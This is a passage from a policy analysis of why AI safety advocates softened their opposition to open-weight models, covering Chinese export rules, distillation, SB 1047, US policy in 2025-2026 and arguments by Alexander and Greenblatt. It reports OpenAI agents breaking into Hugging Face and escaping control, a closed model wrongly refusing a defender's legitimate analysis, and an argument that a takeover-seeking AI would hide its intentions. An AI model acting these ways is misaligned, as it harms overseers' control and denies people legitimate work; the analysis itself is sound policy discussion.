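- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety. The draft does not name the rankings, so this test could catch almost any successful model.

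The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule. Its size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety.

However, the draft is far from a ban on open weights. It exempts technology that is already public. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences once the exporter had registered them. Less than three weeks after the proposal, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters. The release may show that the rules will not stop others like it, but ChinaTalk had pointed out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish quickly.

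Companies had to begin registering exports at once, though it is unclear which activities count. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis dated 20 November, still described the scope of the rules as unsettled. A source quoted in The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* expected the government to adopt the rules by the end of the year. Another said that in the worst case companies might have to maintain separate domestic and overseas versions of a downloadable model. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the proposal shows that Beijing could cut off the supply, which seems about right.

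Some Chinese companies have also begun to hold back voluntarily. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their latest models before releasing them. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reduction was modest. By Moonshot's own figures, quoted in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model solves 81 per cent of the problems on a hard hacking benchmark, against 90.5 per cent without the restriction. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security risks and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights, which is close to what Marks had asked companies to do in 2023.

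Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max private in November but promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. This doesn't necessarily mark a change in approach, because Epoch's data show that Alibaba had already offered Qwen3-Max only through an API in September 2025.

All this makes it hard to defend a p of 1 for the most dangerous models. Chinese companies will very probably keep publishing good open models for some time, but they are much less certain to publish one that could plainly help someone attack a power grid. Under the formula, even a modest chance that they would hold it back gives an American company a reason to wait.

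### Does the lag depend on American models?

Chinese developers may also owe part of their speed to distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of competitors' stronger ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and claimed that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and significantly shortens development.

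Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies serve a government competing with China in technology. Neither document gives an estimate of how many months distillation cuts from the lag. The exchanges may have helped a great deal, or they may only have saved some money on training data for models that would have been nearly as good without them.

If the agencies are right, though, the rival in the substitution argument is not independent of American companies. Part of the lag, L, would depend on how freely those companies sell access to their best models and how well they detect abuse, so they could lengthen it without any agreement with China. Companies can distil only models they can query, and few outsiders could query Mythos Preview. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed by so much at hacking. One possible reason is that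 American models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave a copier with fewer good examples to learn from.

### Which softer statements came after R1?

Several of the best-known mixed statements, by 1a3orn, Marks, Millidge and Ngo, are older than R1, so this explanation cannot cover them.

Millidge and Ngo had also tolerated open models on the condition that they stayed well behind. By their own reasoning, the releases of 2025 and 2026 should have worried them both more. A short lag makes one company's restraint less useful, but it also makes open models more dangerous when they are released.

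Toner, Dickson, Greenblatt, Alexander and Seger made their statements after R1, so Chinese releases could have influenced them. Toner's essay appeared three months after R1, but her argument is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time, which would be true even if every open model were American. She mentions China as a possible thief of American models and as a party to agreements on advanced AI. Greenblatt's and Seger's reasons do not depend on the models being Chinese either.

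Alexander wrote about a month after Kimi K3 appeared, so he had the most reason to invoke the substitution argument, but he attributed his neutrality to his political priorities instead. He also expects open weights to prove unsustainable, which fits badly with the idea that Chinese companies will always publish them.

Chinese releases may have changed what a campaign against open weights could achieve more than they changed what its members believed. In 2023 an advocate could hope that pressure on Meta and a few other Western companies would keep the most capable weights private. By 2026 the same advocate would have to ask for much more, such as an agreement with Beijing or a rule against using Chinese models, an idea Americans were already debating for other reasons.

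## Did American politics make opposition too costly?

Someone who thinks open release is dangerous may still keep quiet if officials won't listen and opponents will punish them for speaking up. If safety advocates kept quiet for these political reasons, they should have said less as the government warmed to open weights and more when it had doubts. It had serious doubts in July 2026, when Kimi K3 alarmed parts of the Trump administration.

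### Biden's order and the NTIA report

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed NTIA to advise him on open weights. 1a3orn, Marks and Filan posted their mixed views within a week. The federal government was then about as willing to consider restrictions as it has ever been, so political hostility to them cannot explain those early posts.

The order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Seger and colleagues had also wanted developers to judge a model by what it could do after hostile fine-tuning.

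After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency concluded that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted or rule out a future need for them. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access to models if the evidence justified it. It also recommended measuring the lag between closed and open models.

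They also admitted a weakness in this plan. Evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had built or released a model with the dangerous ability. The government would be warned in time only if a closed model had the ability first. The plan therefore relied on open models staying behind closed ones, as did Millidge's and Ngo's tolerance of open models.

### California's SB 1047

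The fiercest fight of 2024 was over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. Its sponsors included the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The final version applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Meta's largest open model that year used less than half that much computing.

Developers of such models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The bill did not single out open weights, but two of its duties worried people who publish them:

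- **Shutdown.** Critics read the early text as requiring a developer to be able to switch off every copy of a model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled.
- **Modified versions.** A developer also had to guard against harm from versions that other people had altered. Under an August amendment, anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model became responsible for the result.

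The second amendment helped publishers less than it seemed to. Gopal's team had obtained a version of Llama 2 without safeguards for about $200, so the original developer would still have been responsible for most of the alterations that safety advocates feared. If a future open model could help someone kill thousands of people after $200 of fine-tuning, its developer would have had trouble showing reasonable care in publishing it.

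Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did LeCun, Ng and several California Democrats in Congress. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and Anthropic judged after the August amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The objections of open-source developers may have added to the pressure on him, but he did not mention open weights in the message.

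Safety advocates made concessions on open weights during this fight, months before Trump took office. The sponsors accepted both amendments and kept campaigning for the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require them to withhold a dangerous model. The advocates were asking for less, but they were not necessarily less worried. Hendrycks's 2025 strategy still called for locking down the weights of models that criminals could misuse.

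### Trump's first year

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a big established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the administration published in July 2025, leaves developers to decide whether to open their models and calls for the government to create a supportive environment for open ones. The administration argued that start-ups could build on open models without depending on a closed supplier, and that organisations with sensitive data could run them privately. It also saw a strategic benefit if American open models became the world's standard. Under the plan, NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed monitoring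 open models for danger, would help small businesses adopt them.

The same plan contained measures that safety advocates wanted. It called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, and for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Advocates could therefore work with this administration on biosecurity, but asking it to limit open weights would have failed and might have made officials less willing to listen to them on other issues.

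Toner's essay and Greenblatt's post both appeared between Trump's first orders and the plan, so the dates fit a political explanation, but the arguments fit it less well. Toner argued that any given ability gets cheaper over time, which would be true under any president, and Greenblatt counted the political downsides as one consideration among several.

Advocates who asked for regulation drew attacks. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to shape rules to suit itself (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). Sacks was complaining about state AI laws in general, not open weights. Amodei rebutted the charge within a week, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company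 (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

### July 2026

The administration was less united than its plan suggested. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several curbs on Chinese models that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence.
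- Security agencies considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using the models.
- The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these ideas. By the summer of 2026 some of those officials had left, and the launch of Kimi K3 revived the discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole American technology through distillation. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List.

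Officials had not turned against openness in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, praising legitimate distillation as part of open innovation while condemning covert, large-scale copying. Officials objected to Chinese companies and how they had built their models, and said less about what terrorists might do with the weights.

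The industry responded the day Uren's article appeared. In an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), companies argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a few closed companies miss. They asked Washington to give start-ups more computing power and avoid "premature restrictions".

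The letter began with a little over 20 signatories, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google abstained at first but signed over the first weekend. EleutherAI and Goodfire, an interpretability company, also signed. CEPA reports that nearly 200 start-ups sent a separate letter, arguing that they relied on Chinese open models because they could not afford frontier models. Anthropic signed neither letter and was the only major AI company to refuse the first.

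### Amodei's reply

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement by Amodei denying that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military supremacy or repression. He argued that it hardly matters to that danger whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army.

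He named misuse and misalignment as his second worry, and agreed that open models may carry more risk than closed ones. But a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, he argued, because the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three measures instead:

1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. This would slow the training of powerful Chinese models, whether open or closed.
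2. Crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He thought that it brings Chinese companies to within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need.
3. Require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted the tests to apply worldwide, and thought China might co-operate because it too has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

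Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, citing biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well.

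An incident from the same month supports the signatories on cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, its staff asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion. The model misclassified the request as an attempt at hacking and refused. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), the staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Without a published model that good, they would have had worse tools. But defenders can patch software much faster than they can vaccinate a population, so Amodei may be right about viruses even if the signatories are right about hacking.

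Amodei's third proposal could restrict open weights more than the word "testing" suggests. Suppose a closed model and an equally capable open one could both help someone make a pathogen once their refusals were bypassed. The closed model might pass because its company can police its customers. The open model's developer can't do that, so the model would fail unless its weights lacked the dangerous knowledge. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier releases that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Amodei can truthfully deny asking for a ban on open weights as a category, but the rule he supports could still stop the most capable open models, as Marks admitted his own protocol might.

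People who fear misuse would call that the purpose of the rule. The idea has wide support in principle. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and one of the letter's main promoters, has told American lawmakers that both open and closed models need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. He and Amodei would probably disagree about what should happen to a model that fails the evaluation.

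### The charge of commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to cheap open ones. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, quoted by The Next Web, thought Anthropic refused to sign because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Sacks had written a few days earlier that the leading closed companies wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Fortune (2026) reports that by August he was again describing Amodei's approach as regulatory capture.

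Outside researchers have made a milder version of the charge. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of the safety views are sincere but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices. She thinks they have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties.

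Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies, but that he had never wanted that protection and opposed the ban. This is a fair reply to the charge that he sought a ban, because he argued publicly against one on Chinese models when it was under discussion in Washington. It answers the general charge of self-interest less well, since his measures on chips and distillation would hold back the same Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too, though a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one.

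The companies reportedly lobby differently in private. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately pressing for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Amodei's denial is compatible with restricting particular Chinese companies for distillation, but not with asking for a ban on open models. The source did not say which companies had asked, so the report does not show that Anthropic did.

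Companies that support open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, and Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that host them. If commercial motive discredits Amodei's argument, the same is true of theirs, and readers still have to judge which claims about attack and defence are true.

Anthropic drew criticism for refusing to sign. OpenAI had also warned policymakers about open models, but it avoided most of that criticism by signing. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) portrays Anthropic as isolated in almost every major policy fight, including a quarrel over military use that led the Pentagon to blacklist it in February. As the world's most valuable start-up, Anthropic could withstand some unpopularity, but a small non-profit that depends on goodwill in Washington could not.

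### What Washington decided

The administration backed away from the strongest measures. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating sanctions and trade bans, then held off after objections from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had added no Chinese open-weight company to the Entity List over distillation.

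In early August officials also finished a framework for testing new models. It follows from a 2 June executive order that allows the government up to 30 days to review a powerful model before launch (Fortune, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the framework covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports a clause stating that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. The administration thus adopted Amodei's idea of testing, but made it voluntary and exempted the models that are hardest to control after release.

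The measures the government did take were aimed at China. On 24 July, the date of the companies' letter, the Department of Homeland Security signed an order requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), the order became public only in October and does not apply to private companies. In mid-November the government issued rules against Chinese companies renting advanced American chips remotely, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). These rules are close to Amodei's first proposal.

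Officials have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, a "name and shame" approach that would not restrict that use, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In the same month, two Republican House committee chairmen urged the administration to bar agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. They also wanted American developers of open models to get more computing power, HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* (2026) reports. On 24 November, a White House official described "strong support" for open weights as the administration's long-standing policy, in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

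### Did safety groups use the opening?

For about three weeks in July and August, senior officials were considering restrictions on the world's most capable open models. If a safety organisation had kept quiet only because nobody in power would listen, it now had a reason to speak.

The Center for AI Safety was the most likely group to call for limits on open weights, since it had helped sponsor SB 1047 and its director had not softened. Its newsletter, *AISN #78*, warned that malicious users can strip the safeguards from open models and that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders, but it did not call for a ban or any other limit on open weights. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation and eventually an agreement with Beijing on capabilities that neither government wants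 to spread. The most explicit call for restriction came from CNAS, a national-security think tank, in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a proposal specifically about Chinese models.

The AI safety community put more of its effort that week into the pace of automated AI research than into open weights. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, published a letter asking the American government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. In August Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that some supporters of open weights suspected AI safety advocates of leading the opposition. He called the suspicion reasonable but mistaken.

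Safety groups did not resume their campaign when the government became less hostile to restrictions. This counts against the simplest political explanation, that a hostile government was all that had stopped them.

But the opening did not suit their purposes. Officials were considering whether to let American companies use Chinese models, and as Amodei objected, a ban would not stop terrorists from downloading the weights. Someone could want strict limits on dangerous open models and still see no reason to support such a ban. The testing framework was a better opportunity, because advocates could have asked the administration to include open models in it. There is little public sign that safety groups made this a priority, although Anthropic had argued for testing both open and closed models.

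Safety advocates also faced political pressure from outside the government. While officials were growing more interested in restrictions, more than 200 companies were organising to oppose restrictions, and anyone who spoke up for them would have been accused of working for Anthropic. If safety advocates feared these companies, the administration's doubts gave them no more reason to speak up. Alexander did judge the coalition too strong to fight, but he also thought some dangers could wait.

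Safety groups' public demands on open weights shrank between 2024 and 2026. This began with the amendments to SB 1047, in a Democratic state under a Democratic president. The public record cannot show what the groups asked for in private meetings.

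## Did campaigners stay quiet to save influence for other causes?

Safety groups did little to push for limits on open models in the summer of 2026, when officials were briefly willing to consider them. They may still have thought the models dangerous but preferred to use their influence on something else. Scott Alexander and Ryan Greenblatt both recommended a version of this strategy in print. If that is what happened, the community's beliefs changed much less than its campaigns did.

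### Alexander's argument for waiting

Alexander begins his August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten by claiming that people resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, but once it has begun they resent anyone who urges restraint. He sees this pattern in reactions to the attacks of 11 September, Covid and the Hugging Face break-in. Since campaigning in advance is thankless and takes a lot of resources, he would do it only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would mean acting too late.

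He thinks AI takeover meets that condition. An AI that intended to seize power would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Japan hid its intentions before attacking Pearl Harbor but misjudged its odds, a mistake a superintelligent AI would not make. Learning to align such a system could also take years, so the work has to start before the first warning.

He thinks criminal use of open models does not meet the condition, because the harm will start small and people will see it. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but victims would sue, and a frightened government would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism worries him more, but most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will also make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An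 anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects the government to panic at that point.

An open model could also attempt a takeover, but Alexander thinks closed models will stay about six months ahead and, if companies learn to align them, can warn people and help them prepare. He concedes that nobody knows how to align AI yet, so the big companies have no solution for open models to undermine.

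His last premise is that a fight now would fail. He argues that the companies behind the July letter are powerful and sure they are right, so opposing them would use up all the safety community's goodwill for nothing. *clickyquack's shortform* suggests the coalition will last because many people see open models as their defence against Anthropic and OpenAI gaining enormous profits and power.

Alexander therefore wants safety advocates to publish an honest prediction, take no action, and let governments and civil society respond after the first incident. He thinks they can still support good policies that would harm open weights as a side effect, provided they admit the harm. He also has some sympathy for defenders of open weights, which may determine whether people own their AI or use it on a company's terms. He thinks these defenders deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

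### Will a small disaster come first?

Alexander himself raises the strongest objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between the time AI makes attacks twice as deadly and the time it makes them a thousand times as deadly.

Going from twice as deadly to about a thousand times as deadly takes nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the interval lasts three years. If terrorists attempt an attack once every two years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 78 per cent. If each doubling takes one month, the interval lasts nine months and the chance falls to 31 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how fast deadliness grows compared with how often people try. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent too. One attempt a year would raise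 the 31 per cent to 53 per cent. Even if attempts don't become more frequent, he expects the hacking alone to alarm people enough.

The calculation favors Alexander because it assumes that deadliness grows smoothly, whereas a single open model release could bring several doublings. It also counts every attempt as a warning, although the first serious one might be the catastrophe. A median of zero deaths describes the typical attack but is a poor guide to the worst. Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid, so if he is right, the years before such a pandemic could look reassuring.

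### Would a government react in time?

The Hugging Face break-in was a partial test of Alexander's claim about politics. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), published days after the July letter, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that smaller disasters would probably come first unless the danger arrives too suddenly. But he expects no serious response until something catastrophic happens or people get hurt, and he thinks the muted reaction to the break-in supports this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited Congress that week, and when a reporter asked whether the incident had come up in his meetings, he said "Not really".

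Two members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model in an emergency. It would cover only models that a company hosts, not downloaded copies. By late September AI safety was prominent in Washington, but Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, found that open weights had received "surprisingly little attention". Politicians were reacting to the kind of accident they had seen, which involved agents from a company with closed models.

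The break-in also counts against Alexander's claim that a takeover would come without warning, because agents escaped their developer's control, a small version of what safety advocates fear. He could answer that only clumsy systems will reveal their intentions, and that alignment research needs years either way. Still, his argument depends on a sharper difference between misuse and takeover than there is.

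Open image models have provided a longer test. In his talk, Stephen Casper describes fake sexual images, including images of children, as one of the first areas where AI is doing widespread and devastating harm. He cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such material, that offenders prefer open models because nobody can moderate what happens on a private machine. Washington has not restricted the release of weights in response. Perhaps Alexander's pattern holds only for sudden shocks, and governments get used to harm that builds up gradually.

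Somebody also has to notice that AI was involved. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs the models itself. If they had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen it. Police might find the model after an attack, but if a plot failed unnoticed, nobody would learn that AI had been involved.

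Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that reacting after the first attack is not enough, because even a quick ban could not recall the model used in it. The ban would still come in time to prevent most of the danger if that model only doubled an attack's deadliness, as Alexander expects, but it would not help much if the model made attacks much deadlier than that.

Late reactions can also be harmful. Mowshowitz thinks that once dangerous models have spread, a state trying to regain control might turn to mass surveillance or authoritarian rule, leaving people less free than if the models had been withheld. A commenter under Greenblatt's post worried that a surge of bioterrorism would make society less able to think clearly, as they believed Covid had, just when it had to make decisions about AI.

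### Which statements Greenblatt would avoid

Greenblatt gave similar advice 14 months before Alexander, without relying on a small disaster to alert the government. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives examples of what people who worry mainly about AI takeover should and should not say about models that help amateurs make biological weapons. The table paraphrases six of them.

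| Subject | Avoid | Say, if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Companies now writing a policy should promise not to publish the weights of such models | This company weakened its policy without serious justification |
| A particular release | Publishing this model did more harm than good because it helps amateurs make weapons | This company published a model that exceeded its own limit for open release |
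| Danger thresholds | The company should start withholding weights at a lower level of danger | The company's tests are shoddy and its thresholds poorly justified |

The statements in the last column hold companies to standards they have already accepted, or criticise how companies measure danger. A supporter of open weights could agree with most of them, so they lose campaigners little goodwill. Greenblatt's post also encourages people to press companies to filter virology out of training data and to campaign for better screening of DNA orders. This approach puts less pressure on a company that never made a promise, because nobody can accuse it of breaking one.

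Alexander wants advocates to publish their prediction whatever it is, but Greenblatt asks people focused on takeover not to argue that such a release does more harm than good. He thinks the claim is probably false after counting the effect on takeover risk, and that making it starts a damaging fight. Someone who believes the claim would have only the second reason to keep quiet, and so would be withholding a relevant belief for tactical reasons. Greenblatt still leaves them free to call a release unacceptably dangerous.

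### Fighting early to set a precedent

In about July 2024 a commenter on the newsletter From the New World wrote that much of the pressure against releasing the fairly harmless models of the time came from a wish to get companies used to withholding weights before dangerous models arrived. The commenter thought the pressure would ease if the government set out in advance which capabilities would justify restrictions. This is one person's impression, but if it is correct, part of the earlier opposition was already tactical, and campaigners could drop it without changing their minds about any model.

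Greenblatt is not persuaded by the tactic because it means starting a big fight over a demand the campaigners don't much believe in, for a modest win that might not carry over to later models. He is not sure that campaigning against open weights is ever productive. He also guesses that large companies and governments will not want to publish weights once models can significantly speed up AI research or survive on their own, so the later fight may be unnecessary.

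He admits that a company might profit from publishing even very capable models, because giving away one product can increase sales of another. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if good models are free. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues the opposite, that training costs keep rising and open releases almost certainly do not pay for themselves. The releases depend on temporary conditions, such as overinvestment in AI and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic hold over everyone else. A Chinese company that overtook them would probably stop publishing its best weights. If so, companies would stop because they had taken the lead, which might happen before or after their models became dangerous.

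Waiting also gives the other side time to grow. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a February 2026 post, argues that the economic and political cost of halting the AI race is rising exponentially and that a halt will become politically impossible, probably within a few years. The same may be true of open weights. Many of the businesses that defended them in July 2026 build products on them, and every year of free release adds more that would lose from a ban. Greenblatt gives a good reason not to fight over a weak model, but little reason to think the fight will be easier later. Alexander does give a reason, that the first disaster would make it easier, so his version of the strategy depends on that disaster happening and being small.

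### Stopping the frontier instead

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post of 24 November, names the cause that influence should go to. The post holds that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors until nobody can contain them. The urgent remedy is to stop frontier development, and danielms stresses that this "does not require banning open weight models". The post counts such a ban among measures that are sometimes useful but not necessary, and that may be counterproductive.

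danielms argues that today's open models are not capable enough to improve themselves, and that a smaller company could not download one and use it for this because training and research need far more computing power than the company has. danielms also thinks the frontier companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and that the gap is probably widening. danielms expects companies not to regulate themselves and points to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development.

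danielms works at a company that serves open models and says so at the top of the post. The author's employer would lose from a ban on open weights, which is a reason to check the argument. Its weak point is what happens after a pause. If the leading companies stopped and open models kept trailing them by four to seven months, the open models would soon draw level. To keep the frontier still, the government would then have to stop their developers too. A pause would therefore postpone the fight over open weights, though it would also give society more time to prepare for misuse.

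### What silence costs, and whether it buys anything

Mowshowitz quotes a prediction that disasters involving open weights will vindicate those who warned of them and discredit everyone else. A commenter on Greenblatt's post expected much the same. Alexander's advice preserves this benefit in principle, because he would publish the prediction. But people earn little credit for a warning that nobody hears, and less for a vague one. They would earn more by forecasting a particular kind of attack by a certain date than by saying "Open models will help criminals."

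Mowshowitz thinks people need constant reminding that open frontier models are unsafe, even if they decide the risk is worth taking. But he does not conclude that everyone who says so must campaign for a ban. Discussing a slowdown in AI development, he separates what someone would do with a magic button from what they want governments to attempt, given the drawbacks of enforcement. In the same way, someone can wish that nobody would publish a dangerous model's weights and still oppose a law against it.

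Silence may also earn less goodwill than Alexander hopes. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of leading AI companies, were already calling it an attack on open source, and Mowshowitz thinks they would say the same of a bill that placed no restrictions on open models. When Amodei published an essay in September on slowing the pace of AI, the Spanish technology site Xataka noted in *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* that the essay never used the words "open weights". Xataka argued that closed companies could easily meet most of his proposals but open ones could not, and it treated the plan as a way to shut out competitors. Amodei had publicly stated his position on open weights in July. If even he attracts that suspicion, a group that has never stated a position can expect more of it.

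### Telling tactics from a change of mind

Someone who publishes a prediction but doesn't campaign on it deceives nobody, because anyone can look up their view. But an official who hears nothing from safety organisations may conclude that they no longer see a danger. Alexander's rule about admitting side effects guards against one form of this misunderstanding, because an organisation that backs a halt to frontier training would have to say how the halt would affect open models.

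The "quietly neutral" organisations that Alexander describes are doing only half of what he recommends, unless they have also published a forecast. If an organisation believes open models will probably cause a serious attack but says only that it takes no position, it misleads the public even if everything it says is true.

An outsider can first check whether a campaigner or group has published a dated forecast. Alexander and Greenblatt have both published their expectations, so nobody needs to guess whether their restraint comes from optimism. If a group has no published forecast, it would help to ask it a direct question, such as how likely it thinks an open model is to contribute to a mass-casualty attack by 2030. A group that had changed its mind would have no tactical reason to avoid answering.

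The clearest evidence would be how campaigners respond to a serious attack with an open model. Those who had been saving their influence should then call for restrictions, because they would no longer have a reason to wait, while those who had come to see open release as beneficial would be more likely to defend it. The Hugging Face break-in could not show who belonged to which group, because closed models carried it out and the companies defending open weights remained as strong as before.

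## Do the benefits of open release outweigh the expected deaths?

Ryan Greenblatt advised people worried about AI takeover not to call a dangerous open release a net harm, partly because he thought the claim was probably false. That judgement depends on weighing the people amateur bioterrorists might kill in the next few years against those who might die later if humans lose control of AI.

### A hundred thousand deaths a year

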